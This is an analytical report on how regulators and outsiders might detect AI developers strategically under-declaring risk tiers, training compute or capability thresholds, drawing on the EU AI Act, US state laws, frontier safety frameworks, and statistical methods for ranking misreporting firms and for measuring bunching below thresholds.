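# Detecting gamed self-classification in AI developers' compliance declarations

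## What AI developers classify for themselves

In self-classification, the party subject to a rule decides which of the rule's categories it belongs to. In many countries, for example, people report their own income, and that figure determines the tax they owe. Regulators of vehicle emissions, clinical trials and bank capital also rely on figures from the firms they supervise, because a firm knows its own product better than an official does and inspecting every case beforehand would cost too much. But the firm also bears the cost of complying, so if one category is far more expensive than the next, it has a reason to choose the cheaper one whatever the facts are.

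AI developers now classify themselves on three matters: the legal risk tier of a product, the amount of computing that went into a model (together with the size of the company), and the level of dangerous ability a model has reached. A declaration is a developer's statement to a regulator or the public of the category or level its system falls in. Strategic self-classification means choosing a category for its consequences rather than because the evidence best supports it. Whether comparing declarations across firms and countries could reveal this depends first on what developers declare, who gets to read it, and how much money is at stake.

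### Risk tiers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the European Commission describes as unacceptable risk (which the Act bans), high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements. Most of the requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which spans eight sensitive areas including education, employment, law enforcement and border control.

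For the Annex III uses there is a way out, and the provider (the firm that develops a system and markets it under its own name) takes it alone. Under Article 6(3), which the Commission's online help desk reproduces in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. That exemption applies where the provider intends the system to do any one of these:

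- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a human has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepare the ground for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever else is true of it.

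All four conditions depend on what the provider intends. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider has in mind, as it appears in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. A company selling software that sorts job applications therefore influences its own classification both when it words the purpose and when it matches that purpose to a condition. Because the definition covers sales material, a checker can use advertising as evidence. If the company advertises the tool as finding the best candidate, that is hard to reconcile with a claim that it only does preparatory work.

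No authority approves the provider's conclusion in advance. The provider writes down its assessment before putting the system on the market, gives it to a national authority on request, and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed to drop the registration duty. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators attacked it as a possible enforcement loophole. The legislators kept the duty but with "reduced information requirements", according to *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* by the law firm Travers Smith.

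The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed two items from the form. The marked-up copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* shows that these were the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The seven remaining items, listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, cover who the provider is and who files for or represents it, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the Article 6(3) condition the provider relies on, and whether the system is still on the market. Anyone comparing declarations in the register would see which exemption each company picked but not its reasoning. That stays in the company's own files, which national authorities can request but researchers cannot.

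The database is mostly public, but entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where misclassification might do the most damage, go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Those entries contain even less information than the public ones. The European Commission's *Article 49* lists the form items they include, and the item naming the exemption is not among them, so even officials with access would have to ask the provider which condition it relied on. Systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, are registered nationally instead.

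A provider that accepts the high-risk label has many more obligations. It must have a risk management system, logs, controls on data quality, human oversight, instructions for the organisations that use the system, and a quality management system with named responsibilities. It must also show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. Its registration form has thirteen items rather than seven.

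As of December 2026, there are no register data to study. The amending regulation postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, moving the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The registration duty is in a different section, which kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, the date the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives in its updated timeline. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission would open the register only in the second half of 2027, and that companies might on paper still have had to register by August 2026. Providers may therefore already be required to record a conclusion under an article that does not yet apply, in a database that does not exist.

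A trial website does exist, labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept. Its front page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that systems exempt under Article 6(3) must also be registered. Even a working register may be incomplete at first, because the duty to register arises before a system goes on the market. Systems already on sale when registration actually begins may never appear in it.

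### Training compute and company size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Several laws set thresholds based on it because it is a single number, a developer can work it out before the model is finished, and more compute has generally meant more capable models. For a standard language model, the usual estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would reach 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

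The EU's threshold lies between those two totals. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can handle a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The provider may argue in the same notification that its model should still not be classified as posing systemic risk.

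The developer has less freedom here than under Article 6(3). If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has notified, it can designate the model itself. As EY (2025) noted, it can also designate models below the compute threshold on grounds such as performance or number of users. It can change the threshold too. But the Commission has to find out about a model before it can designate it, and its main source on any particular model's compute is the company that trained it.

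Systemic-risk status brings duties that do not apply to most general-purpose models. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists evaluating models, assessing and mitigating risks, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave), reporting serious incidents to the Commission, and protecting against theft and misuse. Developers send the notification to the Commission rather than the public, but the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

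Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these rules, has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to fine providers that do not comply. The Commission describes the previous year as one of "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers supplied information without the threat of sanctions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) ("When 'unreleased AI models' enter the law's field of view"), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, alongside more than 30 others, and notes that the Commission has not published the full list.

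According to the same commentary, developers also judge for themselves when a model starts to count as general-purpose. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu takes this to mean that the systemic-risk duties may not apply to a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The Commission's account suggests otherwise, at least for notification, since it expects providers to notify it when they know they are developing such a model. A developer that did not want to notify the Commission could still argue that the exclusion applies.

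Two American states use a higher compute threshold than the EU and add a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later retraining and fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

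Most of the burden of complying with California's SB 53 falls only on large frontier developers. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Yet SB 53 has no form on which a company states its compute or size. A developer in effect declares its category by what it publishes, so when it publishes nothing, it is hard to tell whether it is below the threshold or has crossed it without saying so.

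New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two tests and requires large frontier developers to register with the state. Companies that think they qualify will therefore declare their status explicitly rather than by implication.

An outsider could catch a false revenue figure more easily than a false compute figure. A company's revenue also appears in accounts that auditors, investors and tax authorities read, and some of those readers want the figure to be high. Nobody outside the company keeps a comparable record of training compute.

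### Capability levels in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give a person with basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for such abilities, an internal group weighs the results, and the developer records a threshold determination, which is its decision on whether the model has reached the threshold.

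Here the developer both writes the categories and chooses among them. The terms therefore differ between companies, which revise them often. The table gives the terms in the 2025 editions.

| Company and framework | What it calls its levels | What a higher level triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High, Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
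| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Capability thresholds such as CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), matched to AI Safety Levels: ASL-2, ASL-3 and up | The stricter security and usage controls of the next ASL |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), set separately for each kind of risk | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before release |
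| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Moderate, High, Critical | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: development stops |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No ladder of levels; numerical limits on test results, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions | No deployment unless the system stays within the limit |

Anthropic's newer documents drop the CBRN numbering and separate help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. OpenAI and Meta both use the label "High" but define it very differently. xAI applies its limits to a system with its safeguards on, whereas the other four companies mainly assess what the model could do without them.

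Company leaders make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management decides; under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. The declaration usually appears in a system card or model card, which the company publishes alongside a model to describe its tests and their results. The card is public, but the company chooses which evidence to include and keeps the full test records private. A higher level takes more money and time. It can require stronger protection against theft of the model, filters that block some paying customers along with the dangerous ones, a delayed launch, or, in the extreme, no launch.

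These documents began as voluntary promises and now carry some legal weight. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them set their own thresholds. In Europe, most providers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice on systemic risk, which commits them to sending the AI Office a report on each such model. The public does not see these reports in full, so the AI Office may have a fuller account of a threshold determination than the system card gives.

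### Five reasons why declarations differ

Gaming is one of several possible causes when two developers declare different categories for similar-looking systems, or when one developer's declarations change from year to year.

- True difference: the systems really do belong in different categories. One recruitment tool converts applications into a standard format and another ranks the applicants. Both declarations are correct and lawful.
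- Honest disagreement: the rule allows more than one reasonable reading, and the developers read it differently. Two firms sell the same kind of tool for sorting exam scripts, and only one of them believes that sorting is merely "preparatory". This is lawful as far as motive goes, but a firm whose reading turns out to be wrong must still bring its system into line.
- Genuine adjustment: the developer changes the system so that it truly falls on the cheaper side of a threshold. A company ends a training run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the EU's duties begin at 10²⁵. This is lawful even if avoiding the duties was the only reason for doing it.
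- Misreporting: the developer declares a value or category that differs from the true one. A company spends 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and tells the Commission it spent half that. This is unlawful wherever a statute requires the declaration.
- A change in the threshold itself: the system and the developer's candour stay as they were, and the line moves. A company rewrites its framework so that "High" demands more dangerous abilities than before, and a model that would have reached it no longer does. This is lawful, though California requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks and the reasons for them.

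In 2026, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the terms that decide whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. Under the new wording, features that only assist users, optimise performance or add convenience do not perform a safety function, but they can still count as safety components if their failure would endanger people or property. A manufacturer that classified such a feature as high-risk in 2025 but not in 2028 may therefore be following the amendment rather than gaming the classification.

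Classification also leaves plenty of room for honest disagreement. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), until 19 May. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the Article 6(3) exemption could prove narrower than many providers expect. A company that decided in good faith before May that the exemption covered its system could turn out to be wrong.

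Strategic self-classification does not match any one of the five. Its crudest form is deliberate misreporting, but the term also covers a developer that sees two defensible readings, thinks the stricter one is more likely to be right, and bases its declaration on the one that costs less to comply with. An outsider cannot tell this apart from honest disagreement, because the only difference is what the developer believed. The term excludes genuine adjustment, because the resulting declaration is true.

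EU law also distinguishes deliberate misclassification from honest mistakes. The European Commission's *Article 80* makes a provider liable to fines if an authority finds that it misclassified a system as not high-risk "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake first gets a period to correct it. Two companies could therefore file the same wrong entry in the register, but only one would have broken the law by trying to circumvent the requirements. The form has no field that would distinguish the two cases, especially now that the summary of grounds has been removed.

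The law is looser on capability levels. Under a voluntary framework, a company judges whether its model has reached a threshold that the company set itself, and in most places no AI-specific law punishes it for choosing a convenient level. California's SB 53 goes furthest. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large ones to make such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a case there would also depend on what the company knew when it chose the level.

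## What a spread of declarations can and cannot identify

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required certain safeguards if the company declared that a model had reached one of the upper thresholds, for help with weapons or for automating AI research. The company saw no plausible way of building those safeguards in time without pausing development or slowing it drastically. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, said that month that people at the company knew such a declaration could do it great damage and bring the public little visible benefit. He felt heavy pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call.

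*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, lists the same incentive among the company's reasons for changing the policy. Both accounts originate with Anthropic, and Karnofsky was defending the removal of the commitments that caused the pressure, so he had a reason to stress it. Still, companies rarely admit to such an incentive. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, and lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as its current policy. Williams and Freund write that the risk reports it now publishes still leave it "grading its own homework".

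Suppose Karnofsky is right that the pressure was real and that nobody gave in to it. An outsider reading the company's system cards would find one model after another declared below the upper thresholds. They might find exactly the same thing if the company had given in. This is an identification problem, because no number of similar system cards would let the outsider tell which explanation is true.

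### A model of firms that shade the truth

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, worked out what an outsider can learn about gaming from declarations alone. Their main example is Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays private insurers under contract to Medicare according to the diagnoses they report for their members. Some insurers report diagnoses their members do not have, which is illegal and costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. The government rarely punishes this, so nobody knows how large a risk each insurer thinks it is taking.

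In the model, each firm chooses x, the share of its cases that it declares to be in the better-paid category. The true share is t. The firm picks the x that maximises

R(x) − λ · c(x − t)

where R is the reward, c is the cost of departing from the truth (inventing evidence, risking a fine), and λ (lambda) is the firm's personal deterrence factor. A firm with a high λ stays close to the truth, and a firm with a low λ strays further from it. Chang and colleagues assume that:

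- every firm faces the same reward and the same basic cost, so firms differ only in λ and in their true rates;
- declaring more always pays more, though each further increase pays no more than the one before;
- telling the truth costs nothing, and each step away from it costs more than the last;
- the true rate depends only on the characteristics of a firm's cases, and the record of those characteristics is honest;
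- any gap between the declared rate and the true one is gaming.

Under these assumptions, no firm declares a value below its true one. The model also excludes genuine adjustment, which *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) tries to separate from misreporting.

### Why one firm's figures give only a lower bound

If the reward is R(x) = x and the cost is c(x − t) = (x − t)², the firm declares t + 1/(2λ). Chang and colleagues use these functions in an example with two insurers.

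| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence factor λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Declared rate | 0.10 | about 0.14 |
| Lowest λ that fits the declared rate | 5 | 3.66 |

Firm 1 is the worse offender. Its members are healthier than firm 2's, and half of the diagnoses it declares are false, compared with about one in eight at firm 2.

An outsider sees only the declared rates, and each one sets a lower bound on λ but no upper bound. Solving the formula for λ gives λ = 1/(2(x − t)), which still contains the unknown true rate t. For firm 1, with x = 0.10, λ is 10 if the true rate is 0.05 and 50 if it is 0.09, and it grows without limit as t approaches 0.10. The lowest possible value is 5, which applies if t is zero and the firm has invented every diagnosis.

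Ranking firms by that floor would be a mistake because the floor depends only on the declared rate, so the ranking would only reflect how much each firm declares. Firm 2 has the lower floor and would look more willing to game, although it is less willing. Among insurers, the same ranking would accuse the one with sicker members of gaming.

Information about a firm's true rate would raise the floor on λ or create a ceiling, but a more precise measure of its declared rate would not. If an outsider could establish that firm 1's true rate lay between 0.04 and 0.06, its λ would have to lie between about 8.3 and 12.5. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues turn this into a test of whether a firm inflates its rate by more than a chosen amount. The test requires limits on the true rate and exact knowledge of how reward and cost change as a firm declares more. Chang and colleagues doubt that anyone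 could meet those requirements for insurers, and suggest the test may be "of purely technical interest".

### Ranking firms on like cases

Chang and colleagues prove that an outsider can still rank the firms by λ. If two firms had identical cases, and so the same true rate, the one that declared more would have the lower λ. With firm 2's cases, firm 1 would declare 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, against firm 2's 0.137. With firm 1's cases, firm 2 would declare about 0.067, against firm 1's 0.10. Firm 1 declares about 0.033 more in both comparisons, which correctly shows that it has the lower λ. The outsider doesn't need to know the true rate, because it is the same for both firms in each comparison.

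Each patient has only one insurer, so an analyst has to estimate what the other insurer would have declared. Chang and colleagues treat this as a causal question, like estimating what would have happened to a patient on a different drug. This adds three conditions. First, the recorded characteristics must include everything that influences both which insurer a patient has and what an insurer would declare about that patient. Second, the declaration an insurer actually made must be the one it would make if someone assigned it that patient. Third, every kind of patient must have some chance of ending up with every insurer (overlap).

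The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a statistical model to predict a declaration from the characteristics of the case and the identity of the firm.
2. For each pair of firms, take cases that played no part in the training and predict what each firm would declare about them.
3. Average the difference between the two predictions.
4. Sort the firms by these differences, putting those that would declare the most on the same cases at the top.

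Even rough predictions put two firms in the right order, as long as the error is smaller than the real gap between them.

The order does not determine how much each firm inflates. On firm 1's members, the two firms would declare 0.10 and 0.067, and the true rate could be anything from zero to 0.067. If it is 0.067, firm 2 is honest and a third of firm 1's declarations are false. If it is zero, all of both firms' declarations are false. If the assumptions hold, the gap proves that firm 1 inflates by at least 0.033, but it proves nothing about firm 2. Inflation that all firms share cancels out of every comparison, so an industry in which every firm exaggerated equally would look the same as an honest one.

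### How the ranking performed

Chang and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They created 20 firms with 500 cases each, assigned each firm a λ, and varied how much the firms' cases differed. In the harder versions, the firms most willing to game had the lowest true rates, like firm 1 in the example.

In one of these harder versions, an auditor who inspected the seven firms at the top of the list would have caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. With a common anomaly detector, which looks for cases unlike their neighbours, the auditor would have caught 52%. In the hardest version, the best causal method scored 0.84 across all possible numbers of audits. Ranking firms by declared rate scored 0.30, which was worse than picking them at random, at 0.47. When all the firms had similar cases, the causal method had no advantage. It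 scored 0.61 and the anomaly detector 0.65, a difference well within the noise.

These results provide little evidence about whether the assumptions are true, because Chang and colleagues generated the data from their own model and made every condition hold. They also picked the λ values so that ranking by declared rate would succeed in the easy versions and fail in the hard ones.

Their test on real data was less convincing. They lacked records from private insurers, so they used 37,893 people in the government-run part of Medicare, where doctors and hospitals also have a reason to record extra diagnoses. They treated each state as a firm, used demographic details and 2018 diagnoses to predict who would receive a diabetes diagnosis in 2019, and ranked the states. Nobody knows the true ranking, so they checked theirs against 104 statistics about each state's health system.

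Four of the five statistics that rose most closely with the ranking measured how common for-profit providers were, which fits the suspicion that such providers game more. But the correlations were weak, and only the strongest of the five, at 0.29 with a p-value of 0.036, passed the usual 0.05 cut-off. With 104 statistics, about five would pass by chance even if none were related to gaming. Chang and colleagues call the exercise exploratory, and acknowledge that many of the correlations are not significant and that differences in the quality of care could explain the ranking.

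Another weakness of the set-up is that the 2018 diagnoses used to match similar patients come from the same providers, with the same incentive. If a state's doctors exaggerate every year, their patients look sicker on paper than they are, so the procedure compares them with people who really are sicker and misses some of the exaggeration.

### Reversing the model for AI developers

An AI developer usually gains by declaring that few of its systems belong in the costly category. Let x be the share it declares and t the true share. With the same simple functions and the reward reversed, x = t − 1/(2λ). Since t cannot exceed 1, λ must be at least 1/(2(1 − x)), which is its value if all the systems truly belong in the costly category. Suppose a company has 100 products on the EU's list of sensitive uses and declares 40 of them high-risk. Its λ is at least 0.83. If 60 of the products really are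 high-risk, its λ is 2.5, and if 40 are, the company is perfectly honest.

Declarations identify even less when a developer declares nothing over the line, as often happens with capability thresholds. A share cannot fall below zero, so a scrupulous developer with harmless models and an unscrupulous developer with dangerous ones would both declare zero. The declarations then no longer give even a lower bound on λ, and two developers that both declare zero on similar cases tie in the ranking, however different they are.

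Whether the ranking works for developers that do differ depends on the assumptions. The first is that every developer faces the same reward. This is roughly true of the EU AI Act's risk tiers, where any provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption escapes the same duties, though those duties would burden a small company more than a large one. It is not true of safety frameworks. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in only nine.

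Two models from April 2026 show how much differences between developers' policies can affect what they declare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI declared its model High for cyber risk, which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the company had nothing to declare, although by Anterola and colleagues' reading its model met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave defenders early help in patching their software. A comparison of the formal determinations alone would have made Anthropic look like the laxer company.

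A developer may sometimes gain by declaring high. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview's capabilities "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders and may earn the laboratory an outside reward, but it also gives a rival some evidence that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often. In Chang and colleagues' model, the temptation to declare low is then greatest where the true level is most likely to be high, and two equally honest companies would declare at different rates.

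Ding also finds that a larger reward for reporting can produce more warnings and more racing by rivals, while rivals learn no more from each warning than before about how advanced its sender is. An observer who studied only the published warnings could miss the extra racing. This result is theoretical, and Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

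### Finding like cases among AI models

To compare two developers on like cases, an outsider needs models that are alike in everything that ought to affect the declaration. For capability thresholds, that means similar scores on the same tests under the same conditions. The network attack comes closer to meeting this standard than most tests, but the results depend heavily on how much text the model may generate. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in one evaluation and six of ten in the next. Ten attempts are also very few. If two models each had a 40% chance of completing the attack on each attempt, their results would differ by four or more completions about one time in nine.

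Many of the other test results come from developers' private tests. The Medicare study has the same weakness, because the company that gains from a low declaration also supplies the evidence for judging which models are alike. A developer that tested its model half-heartedly would make it look weaker than it is, so its low declaration would look normal.

Even with perfect test results, companies would often be judging their models by different criteria. OpenAI's cyber threshold concerns what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's concerns whether the model would add to expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's, so the two companies could make different declarations about the same model and both be right.

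Overlap between developers' models is also poor at the frontier. Anterola and colleagues list results on the network attack for six models released between August 2024 and April 2026, and only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview ever completed it. At that level of ability, there was one model from each of two companies. When one company is clearly ahead, its best model has no comparable model from a competitor, so a statistical method can only extrapolate from weaker models to what a competitor would have declared. This would be true even with many more developers.

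The EU's risk tiers look more promising. Many vendors sell similar software for sorting job applications, so there should be comparable cases once the register opens. But the main characteristic the register will record is the software's intended purpose, which each vendor describes in its own words.

### When honest developers disagree

Chang and colleagues' procedure counts every remaining difference between firms as gaming, which they list as a limitation because some doctors may be better at spotting disease. There is much more room for honest disagreement about AI models. Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". On biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory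 trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic has an interest in this account, because ambiguity excuses a convenient declaration as well as a cautious one, but its rivals have run into the same difficulty.

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are worded similarly, but their determinations in 2025 differed. In May, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold. Later that year, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence about GPT-5 but would treat it as High as a precaution. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the equivalent level. An analyst who treated these cases as alike and applied Chang and colleagues' procedure would conclude that Google DeepMind was the company most willing to game. But Gemini 3 Pro may have been less useful for developing biological weapons, or Google DeepMind may have weighed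 similar evidence differently. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have declared a higher level than the true one out of caution. The model excludes this last possibility because it assumes that nobody misreports against their own interest. An analyst using it would therefore mistake a developer that reported accurately among over-cautious competitors for the one most willing to game.

Anthropic's April 2026 determination for Claude Opus 4.7 shows how fine the judgement can be. It concerned the higher threshold, for significant help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that, if the wording was taken "at face value", this model and "many models already" gave such help. It rejected this literal reading on the grounds that it did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and declared that the model had not crossed the threshold. The reading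 it chose was also less burdensome for the company. That reading may well have been the better one, but outsiders can debate this only because Anthropic published its reasoning. A developer that noticed the literal reading and did not disclose it would have made the same declaration.

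## Clustering just below a threshold

Analysts can rank developers by what they would declare about the same system only if the developers have similar systems. When a category depends on a number, such as training compute or revenue, analysts can instead look for bunching, an excess of declared values just on the favourable side of the threshold. Suppose a tax office monitors firms more closely once their revenue passes €6 million. If far more firms report €5.95 million than €6.05 million, the difference is more likely due to the closer monitoring than to chance.

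How many firms count as "far more" depends on the counterfactual distribution, which is the spread of values firms would have declared without the threshold. The analyst has to estimate this distribution because nobody can observe it.

### Counting the excess

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the declared values into narrow bins of equal width and count the cases in each.
2. Mark out a window around the threshold that covers every bin the threshold might have swollen or emptied.
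3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window.
4. Extend the curve across the window to get a predicted count for each bin there.
5. Below the threshold, subtract the predicted counts from the actual ones.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, a study of public purchasing in Colombia, write the curve as a polynomial. They divide each value by its threshold, so that the threshold is always at 1:

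n_j = β₀ + β₁(z_j − 1) + β₂(z_j − 1)² + … + β_p(z_j − 1)^p + γ_j + ε_j

Here n_j is the number of cases in bin j, z_j is the bin's position, the β terms set the shape of the curve, and ε_j is random error. The degree p limits how often the curve can bend. The term γ_j applies only inside the window, where it absorbs whatever is unusual about each bin so that those bins do not pull on the curve. The predicted count, ĉ_j, is the polynomial without γ_j and ε_j. Two results follow:

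B = sum of (n_j − ĉ_j) over the window's bins up to the threshold

b = B ÷ average predicted count in those bins

Suppose the curve predicts 20 cases in each of the two bins just below a threshold, but together they hold 65. Then B is 65 − 40 = 25 cases, and b is 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 bins. b also gives a rough idea of how far firms moved. If the 25 extra cases came from just above the threshold, where there would also have been about 20 per bin, they would have filled the first 1.25 bins there. With bins €10,000 wide, the firm that moved furthest would have moved down by about €12,500.

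Of the 65 cases just below the threshold, 25 are there because of it, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 40. An inspector who picked one of the 65 at random would have a 38% chance of finding a firm that had moved, and that firm might have moved lawfully.

A simpler method, the density test, checks only whether the distribution jumps at the threshold. *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation* (Rosenman and Rajkumar, 2019) explains McCrary's 2008 version. The analyst estimates the height of the distribution just below and just above the threshold. If nobody manipulates the values, the two heights should be about equal.

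### Pakistani tax brackets

The method comes from research on income tax. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Saez (2010) measured bunching at "kinks", where the tax rate on each further unit of income goes up. At a "notch", the whole tax bill jumps. Legal thresholds for AI are notches, because a developer that crosses one takes on a set of duties all at once.

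*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012; final version 2013) adapted the method to notches. The data covered every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Pakistan taxed a person's entire income at a single rate, which rose at each bracket boundary, creating a notch. For self-employed people, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one rupee more cost them about 7,500 rupees in tax.

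Tax returns clustered just below the boundaries, especially where the rate jumped further. In a range just above each boundary, people could have kept more money and worked less by reducing their income. Yet between 50% and 80% of the self-employed people predicted to be in that range stayed there, as did about 90% of wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to inattention, misunderstanding of the tax rules and the difficulty of adjusting one's income. A cluster can therefore be small even when the incentive is strong.

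A 2008 reform removed the jumps for wage earners, and the clusters disappeared with them, except for a small one at 500,000 rupees, where an exemption from filing a tax return still ended.

The data on wage earners also helped separate genuine adjustment from misreporting. Employers reported wages to the tax authority, so employees could hardly understate them, but could more easily understate other income or inflate deductions. Bunching in employer-reported wages was about two-thirds as large as bunching in taxable income, so Kleven and Waseem infer that about two-thirds of the response was genuine adjustment.

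A Pakistani income tax threshold put people in a category, much as AI rules do. Anyone who got at least half their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, and anyone below half paid the wage earners' rates. Too many people reported a share just under 50% and far too few just over it, apart from a group at exactly 50%, where the higher rates applied. That group may have entered the same round figure for both kinds of income, or they may have been trying to game the rule and misread which side of the threshold 50% was on.

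### Spanish firms avoiding closer scrutiny

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied a threshold that changes how closely the authorities watch a firm. Since 1995, a special unit of the Spanish tax authority has monitored firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Tax rates and reporting duties are the same above and below the threshold, but the special unit has more auditors per firm, with better qualifications. The study covers 285,570 firms that reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

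An unusually large number of firms reported revenue just under €6 million. The average reduction in reported revenue was about €94,000, or 1.6%, including firms that had a reason to respond but did not. Firms that did respond reduced it by somewhere between €276,000 and €520,000. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no similar clustering at another revenue threshold, below which firms paid five percentage points less corporate tax. For many firms, staying under €6 million to avoid the auditors apparently mattered more than a lower tax rate.

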